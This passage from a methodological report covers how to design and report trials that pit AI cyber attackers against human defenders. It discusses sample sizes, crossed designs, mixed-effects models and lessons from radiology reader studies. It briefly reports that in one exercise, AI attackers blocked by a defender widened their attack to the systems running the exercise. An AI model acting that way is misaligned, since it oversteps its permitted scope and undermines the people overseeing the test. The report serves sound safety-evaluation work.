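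Treating every run as independent in a statistical test makes this worse. With 60 runs per model and three defenders in each group, the two identical models would appear significantly different in about a third of trials, compared with the usual false positive rate of 5%. Even with an SD of 0.08, the rate would be about 13%.

Nyberg and colleagues' small test has this problem, although they did not set out to compare attackers by their success against people. The exploring version of Lore did almost four times as much damage as the direct one when there was no defence, but less damage against people (1,806 points compared with 2,141). Because no one faced both versions, people may find the exploring version easier to stop, or the two people who faced it may have been better defenders than the other three.

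A team's score also depends on how hard the attackers try, which can vary from team to team. At the national student final, the two professionals who attacked the AI team did not attack the students, so the AI's seventh place may partly reflect who was attacking it. Anthropic's Claude model came 10th of 28 as a defender in a 2025 qualifying round, but the attackers targeted it less aggressively than they did the human teams. At the western regional final, according to qweary, the lead attacker sometimes wanted more or less pressure on particular teams.

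When people direct the AI agents, the operators' skill also affects the results. qweary found that the same set of agents gave vastly different results depending on how familiar the operator was with language models. If a strong operator uses the new model and a novice uses the old one, the comparison is unfair even when both face the same defenders.

The confusion can also hide real progress. If a new model is better at getting past defenders but is tested against a stronger group than its predecessor was, the two success rates may look the same. A laboratory relying on this comparison would conclude that the new model was no more dangerous.

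### What a single "human baseline" hides

Reports on AI systems often compare them with a single figure for human performance. *SIR-Bench* tests an AI that investigates attacks rather than one that carries them out. The AI caught 97.1% of attacks, and the paper says that tier-2 analysts typically catch about 85–90%. The AI's figure comes from 475 attack cases, and its results had a standard deviation of 1 to 3 percentage points over ten runs. The paper attributes the human figure to "SOC operational data" but doesn't give the number of analysts, a citation or a standard deviation.

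Readers can't tell whether the range of 85–90% describes the spread among analysts or the uncertainty about their average. If it describes the average, the share of analysts who are as good as the AI depends heavily on the missing SD. Assuming an average of 87.5% and a beta distribution again, about 7% of analysts would match or beat the AI's 97.1% with an SD of 0.08, and about 42% would with an SD of 0.17.

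The comparison may also involve different alerts, since nothing in the paper indicates that the analysts judged the benchmark's cases. If the alerts in the operational data were harder than the benchmark's, the analysts would look worse than they were.

Publishing only the leading results also hides the spread, because any team that missed attacks would be left out. Standoff (2025) listed the top three teams defending an oil and gas company in an earlier exercise with human attackers. All three investigated 7 out of 7 attacks, so a baseline drawn from them would be 100% with no variation. Yet their average investigation times were 6 hours 45 minutes, 13 hours 56 minutes and 20 hours 10 minutes. Against an intruder who needed ten hours, only the first team would typically have finished in time.

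A human baseline is more useful when it includes the number of defenders, the number of attacks each one faced and their individual scores. Readers can then estimate the spread and see whether the AI beats the average defender, most defenders or the best one.

### One strong team or defenders in general

A trial doesn't need a sample of defenders if it concerns only one team. For example, a bank may want to know whether an AI system can get past its own SOC, and how that SOC compares with others is then irrelevant. If the team catches 78% of attacks over 60 independent runs, the interval is about ±10 percentage points, and more runs will keep narrowing it.

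The same is true of a trial of whether an AI can beat a named strong team at all. If it does so repeatedly under fair conditions, it has the ability, however it would perform against other teams. AISI drew a similar conclusion from its undefended network, where three successes in ten attempts were enough to show that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own. A laboratory that wants early warning of a dangerous ability may reasonably spend its money on one excellent team, since recruiting 25 mediocre defenders could cost more and address a less urgent question.

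A small sample can also settle a comparison when the gap is large. In Nyberg and colleagues' trial, the best automated defender had an average cost of 5,812 points against the direct version of Lore, with simulated staff using the network. The three people who faced the same conditions had an interval whose upper end was 4,360, well below that. This suggests that people with similar experience would, on average, do better than that automated defender at this task.

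Even a claim about one team has limits, because a SOC's night shift may be weaker than its day shift and the team may be different a year later. If the organisers want to know how the SOC will perform whoever is on duty, they have to sample its staff.

An AI that beats an excellent team would probably beat most ordinary ones too, although not all, because analysts who are equally good overall can miss different attacks. If the excellent team stops the AI, that is only weak evidence that a typical company could. For example, the ten teams at the national student final had all won regional contests, so an attack that failed against them might still work against the teams they had beaten.

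A claim about defenders in general needs many defenders, even when the results are unanimous. Suppose, for simplicity, that each defender either always stops a particular AI or never does. If the AI gets past all three defenders in a trial, up to 63% of defenders in general could still stop it (a one-sided 95% limit). The limit is 26% if it gets past ten out of ten, and 11% if it gets past 25 out of 25. If every defender in the trial stops the AI instead, the same limits apply to the share of defenders in general who might fail to stop it.

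These limits hold only if the trial's participants are a random sample of the defenders the claim covers. Three volunteers from one company, or 25 contest winners, are not a random sample of the people who monitor ordinary networks. Adding more contest winners would narrow the interval without making it apply to other defenders.

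## Which trial designs cope with few defenders?

Few organisers can recruit 25 defenders. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends testing AI attackers against active defenders, but warns that such tests are much more complex and expensive than attacks on unguarded systems. A small trial can sometimes show whether one AI model is harder to stop than another, provided the same people face both, but it can't give a precise hit rate for defenders in general.

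### Every defender faces every model

In a crossed design, each defender faces every AI model in the trial, and the analysis compares each person's results across the models. A strong defender does well against all of them, so their skill doesn't favour any one model.

| Defender | Hit rate against old model | Hit rate against new model | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 85% | 10 |
| 2 | 78% | 66% | 12 |
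| 3 | 61% | 53% | 8 |
| Average | 78% | 68% | 10 |
| SD (points) | 17 | 16 | 2 |

The three defenders differ greatly in skill, but their hit rates all fall by about the same amount against the new model. The average drop is 10 points, with a 95% interval of ±5 points. If six different people had produced these six hit rates, three against each model, the interval would be ±38 points and the organisers couldn't tell which model was harder to stop.

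Crossing does not remove differences in how people respond to particular attackers. One model might hide in web traffic and another might steal passwords, and a defender may be good at spotting only one of these. If the three drops were 30, 10 and −10 points, the average would still be 10, but the interval would be ±50.

Chance also affects the comparison. The next table gives the interval for the difference between the two models, in percentage points, assuming defenders in general vary as these three do.

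| Defenders facing each model | Runs per defender against each model | Different defenders for each model | Same defenders for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | ±43 | ±33 |
| 3 | 200 | ±38 | ±11 |
| 10 | 6 | ±22 | ±17 |
| 10 | 20 | ±18 | ±9 |

Extra runs with the same people are more useful in a crossed design, because luck causes most of the remaining uncertainty. But if the true drop had an SD of 10 points across people instead of 2, three defenders who each did 200 runs against each model would still leave an interval of ±27 points. Doing that many runs is also impractical unless each is very short. Nyberg and colleagues allowed two hours per run, and at that length even 20 runs against each of two models would take each defender 80 hours.

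### Learning and leftovers

Defenders learn during a trial. Suppose their detection rate is 8 points higher in their second session because they know the network better. If everyone faces the old model first, a true drop of 10 points will look like a drop of 2. If half the defenders start with the new model instead, their drop will look like 18 points, and the average of the two halves will be correct. This requires an even number of defenders. The analysis should also account for session order, or the effect of learning will look like disagreement between defenders.

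With three models, organisers can use a Latin square, in which each model comes first, second and third equally often. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US medical-device regulator, the FDA, suggests this arrangement for studies of radiologists. One defender faces the models in the order A, B, C, another in the order B, C, A and a third in the order C, A, B. However, A comes immediately before B twice and never immediately before C. Balancing this too requires all six possible orders, and so at least six defenders.

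Balancing the order works only if defenders learn as much about the old model's attacks from the new model's as they do the other way around. Otherwise, the average will be wrong.

The FDA guidance recommends at least four weeks between readings of the same images, so that radiologists forget them. A gap would help less in an AI intrusion trial, because defenders might forget which machine the intruder used but remember how to investigate. Organisers can change the network or the intruder's goal for each session, and rotate these scenarios among the models so that no model always gets the easiest one. A practice session would let defenders do some of their learning before the trial starts.

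Researchers must also restore the network after every run. RAND observed one AI model using progress that a different model had made earlier, which saved time and money. In a crossed trial, this would make whichever model attacked second look more capable.

### Treating defenders and scenarios as samples

A new model may beat an old one on one network and not on others. To draw conclusions about other networks and other people, the analysis has to treat both the scenarios and the defenders as samples. A mixed-effects model does this by splitting each result into parts:

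result = overall average + effect of the AI model + defender's skill + scenario's difficulty + how this defender responds to this model + how this scenario suits this model + everything else.

The effect of the AI model is "fixed" because the organisers want to know about those particular AI models. The effects of defenders and scenarios are "random" because the organisers could have used other defenders and scenarios. For outcomes with two possible values, such as hit or miss, a variant of the statistical model estimates the odds of a hit.

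*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) explains why psychologists need this method when a sample of people responds to a sample of words or faces. Researchers often average each person's responses and then run an ordinary test, which ignores the variation between the words or faces. This produces too many false positives, and the findings may not hold for other words or faces.

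Their formula for a fully crossed experiment also shows how much precision a trial can achieve. In simpler notation, with one run for every combination of defender, scenario and model,

variance of the estimated difference = D²/p + S²/q + 2W²/(pq),

where p is the number of defenders and q the number of scenarios. D is the standard deviation, across defenders, of the true difference between the two AI models, and S is the same for scenarios. W is the standard deviation of the luck in a single run. The defenders' general skill does not appear in the formula because crossing has cancelled it.

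Adding scenarios shrinks the last two terms but leaves D²/p unchanged. Suppose the new model lowers hit rates by 10 points on average and D is also 10 points. With three defenders, even an unlimited number of scenarios would give only an 18% chance of a statistically significant result. With ten defenders, the chance could reach about 80%. Likewise, if S is 10 points, a trial with three scenarios can't have more than an 18% chance, however many defenders take part.

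Judd and colleagues say that this limit surprises many researchers, who assume that enough participants will always make up for a small set of materials. They cite a review of one field in which the average study had 80 participants judge only 12 people or items. If participants and materials vary about equally, researchers usually gain more by enlarging the smaller sample.

They also show that an experiment can be more powerful when participants don't all see the same material. If 30 people each give 15 responses, they could all judge the same 15 items, or each could judge a different 15, which makes 450 items in all. If 450 is too many, researchers can form three groups of ten and give each group its own 15 items, for a total of 45. An AI intrusion trial could similarly divide 12 defenders into three groups of four and give each group its own five scenarios. The trial would then cover 15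 scenarios, though each defender would face both models in only five.

A mixed-effects model cannot make up for having very few defenders. With three or four, its estimate of D can be zero, which makes the interval far too narrow.

### How radiology manages with few readers

Researchers who test medical imaging systems face much the same problem, because radiologists are expensive and differ in skill. The researchers usually run a multi-reader multi-case study, in which several radiologists ("readers") interpret the same patients' images with each system. The analysis allows for variation among both readers and patients.

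*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) demonstrates the method on a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta using two kinds of MRI scan. Of the 114 patients, 45 had a tear. The radiologists' average area under the curve was 0.941 with one kind of scan and 0.897 with the other, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Hillis and Schartz then calculated how many patients a similar study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05.

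| Radiologists | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | More than 2,000 |
| 5 | 213 |
| 6 | 170 |
| 8 | 134 |

If the researchers wanted to draw conclusions only about the five radiologists in the study, they would need only 126 patients instead of 213. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four radiologists, and preferably more, for a result meant to apply to others. With fewer, they advise limiting the conclusions to the people who took part. They also calculate that, with about 135 patients, a crossed study needs 8 radiologists, while a study with different radiologists for each system needs 20.

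Most studies use slightly more than the minimum. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* (Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 51 studies. They had 2 to 258 readers, with a median of 6, and 92% were fully crossed. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies of radiologists working with and without AI. These had 2 to 18 readers, with a median of 5.5.

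Researchers use several readers instead of one because each extra case read by the same person tends to add less information. Dendumrongsup and colleagues explain that once a radiologist has read 20 cases, asking a different radiologist to read the same 20 provides more information than giving the first one 20 more. Some researchers also choose the number of readers based on how much they expect readers to differ. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a 500-case study in Singapore, had 17 readers, including nine trainees, because its researchers expected trainees to vary more than senior staff.

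The median of six readers reflects custom and doesn't show that six are enough. When studies in the earlier review found no significant improvement, the usual explanation was that the sample was too small. Radiologists can also judge far more cases than a defender can. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated synthesized mammography as a standalone alternative to digital mammography*, each of 12 readers interpreted 100 cases twice. A trial in which six defenders each faced five intrusions would provide much less information.

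Each defender can face only some of the scenarios, which makes it easier to fit the trial around people's shifts. *Expanding to Arbitrary Study Designs* (2023) describes methods for studies in which readers have different workloads or receive random batches of cases. Testing each defender with every AI model matters more than testing each one on every scenario.

### Replaying recorded intrusions

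Recording an AI attacker's intrusions lets every analyst see the same attack, just as every radiologist in a multi-reader study sees the same images. Without a recording, the attacker might take a different route through the network each time. Organisers let each AI model attack a monitored network, save the logs and alerts, and replay them to as many analysts as they can find. The analysts can work at different times and places, and nobody has to rebuild the network between sessions. If organisers replay the recording at its original speed, they can also measure how long analysts take to notice the intrusion.

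Organisers still need several recordings of each model, because a single one may show an unusually careless or lucky attack. The number of recordings replaces q in the formula above.

The main drawback of a recording is that it does not react to the defender. If an analyst disconnects a machine, the recorded intruder carries on regardless, whereas a real AI attacker may change its approach. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, AI attackers blocked by a defender widened their attack to include the systems running the exercise. Analysts also have only the evidence that the organisers saved, so they can't examine a suspicious machine in a way that nobody anticipated.

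A replay therefore measures detection, but not whether the defender would have stopped the intruder. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, for example, one AI defender noticed the attacker in about 20 minutes, roughly ten times as fast as another, but this did not reduce the number of machines the attacker took over. It left stolen passwords unchanged and locked itself out, among other mistakes. Organisers could replay recordings to many analysts to estimate detection, and run a few live sessions to see what happens after it.

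### Hiding attacks in a SOC's ordinary traffic

Analysts in a trial usually know that an attack is coming. Organisers can avoid this by adding scripted attacks to the traffic that a SOC already monitors. Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020) present a free tool for this in *SAIBERSOC*. They took the idea from a gravitational-wave observatory, where scientists add artificial signals to check whether the detection system finds them.

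The tool stores recorded network traffic from different stages of an attack, such as scanning for targets or breaking in. A researcher assembles these pieces into a complete attack and changes the network addresses to match the organisation's own. The tool then plays the attack into the SOC's sensors, which raise alerts as they would for a real one. Because the researcher knows what the attack contained, software can check the analysts' reports against it.

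Rosso and colleagues tested the method on 124 master's students in 63 groups, nearly all of them pairs. They used a copy of a university department's SOC, with recorded instead of live traffic. About half the groups used the detection software's default rules. For the others, the researchers switched off 14% of the active rules, which reported policy matters such as the use of chat programs and were unrelated to the attacks. Each group had 50 minutes to find two attacks. One imitated the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices, and set off several high-priority alerts. The other exploited a flaw in the Exim mail server and set off only one.

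| Attack | Found with default rules (32 groups) | Found with fewer rules (31 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai | 10 (31%) | 12 (39%) |
| Exim | 9 (28%) | 17 (55%) |

The difference was statistically significant for Exim (p = 0.03) but not for Mirai. Removing irrelevant alerts apparently helped people notice Exim, the quieter attack, but did not significantly improve their descriptions of how either attack had worked.

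The experiment shows that the method can detect the effect of a change in a SOC's set-up, but detecting even a large effect took 63 groups. The experiment doesn't show how much individuals differ, because students worked in pairs and each pair faced each attack once. The students also knew there would be at least one attack and earned credit for finding an attacker, so the experiment did not test analysts who expect an ordinary shift.

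Adding scripted attacks to a working SOC's data would measure analysts at their normal pace, with their own tools and colleagues to consult, but the attacks can't adapt. If the researcher adds only network traffic, the targeted computer will show no trace of a break-in, and an analyst who checks it may reasonably dismiss the alert. An analyst who believes the attack might shut down a real server, so someone in charge has to know about the test and be ready to intervene.

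Researchers also can't add many attacks without making them unrealistically common. A useful ranking of analysts who differ as much as Layman and Roden's volunteers requires 20 attacks per person, which would take nearly five months to collect at one attack per analyst per week.

### Measuring defenders beforehand

Organisers can also give every defender the same triage test before the trial and adjust the trial results for their scores. If a group scored above average on the test, they adjust its results against the AI downward. This is most useful when each person can face only one AI model, for example because they would learn too much from facing the first one.

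The benefit of adjusting for a test score depends on how well the test predicts performance in the trial. Suppose defenders' true hit rates have an SD of 17 points. A test with 20 attacks would have a reliability of 0.8, and if it measured exactly the skill that the trial requires, adjusting for it would reduce the unexplained SD to about 8 points. If test scores correlated at only 0.5 with true hit rates in the trial, the unexplained SD would fall to about 15 points. Nobody yet knows which figure is more realistic for triage tests and live intrusions.

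Three defenders are too few to show how strongly test scores are related to performance in the trial, so organisers would have to estimate this from a larger group that had done both. Even without that estimate, the scores show how the defenders compare with other analysts. If 50 other analysts have taken the test and all three defenders score in the top fifth, readers know that the trial's results describe strong defenders.

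A triage test with 20 attacks and 20 harmless alerts would take nearly seven hours at ten minutes per alert. Taking the test may also make defenders more willing to escalate alerts in the trial. The test leaves out skills such as containing an intruder, so the adjustment can't correct for differences in those skills.

### The same tools and procedure for everyone

Organisers could reduce the variation among defenders by giving them all the same tools and written procedure, as the Eindhoven experiment suggests. With less variation, a trial needs fewer people. But Judd and colleagues point out that making any sample more uniform means the conclusions no longer apply to people outside it.

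If the procedure helps weaker analysts most, the trial will show only how well the AI does against defenders who follow it. Most SOCs may have no such procedure, and the AI could be much more successful there. The result is still useful to a company that requires the procedure in its own SOC.

Organisers sometimes have to use standard tools because people need access to the test network, but they can still let defenders investigate in their own way and give everyone enough practice to learn the software. They should also describe the set-up in detail, because it can affect the results. In the experiment with the Mirai and Exim attacks, a change in the alert rules nearly doubled the share of groups that found the quieter attack.

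### What a trial report should state

A report should state how many defenders took part, how experienced they were and how the organisers recruited them. It should also state what the defenders knew about the attack in advance, and which AI models they faced and in what order. In radiology, 11 of the 51 studies that Dendumrongsup and colleagues reviewed did not describe the experience of the people who read the images.

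Trials should report results separately for each defender. Only 6 of the 51 radiology studies showed a curve for each reader, and most of the others with curves gave only an average. For an AI intrusion trial, a table with one row per defender would be enough.

Each row should list hits and false alarms separately. A defender who disconnects every machine will stop every intrusion, but no company could work that way. Organisers therefore need to include harmless activity in the trial and count how often defenders act on it. The FDA guidance recommends taking hit rates from readers' explicit decisions, and suggests that readers give a yes-or-no answer first and then a confidence rating. Defenders could do the same for each alert.

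The report should also give the time from the start of each intrusion to its detection, and include the intrusions that nobody detected. Suppose a defender detects one intrusion after one hour and another after three, but misses a third during an eight-hour session. An average of two hours would leave out the miss. The report should list the third intrusion as "not detected within eight hours" and record when each intruder reached its goal.

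Finally, the intervals should reflect the number of defenders and scenarios, not just the number of runs. The FDA guidance similarly recommends intervals that allow for variation among both readers and cases. Hillis and Schartz ask researchers to state whether their conclusions apply to other readers, other cases or both.
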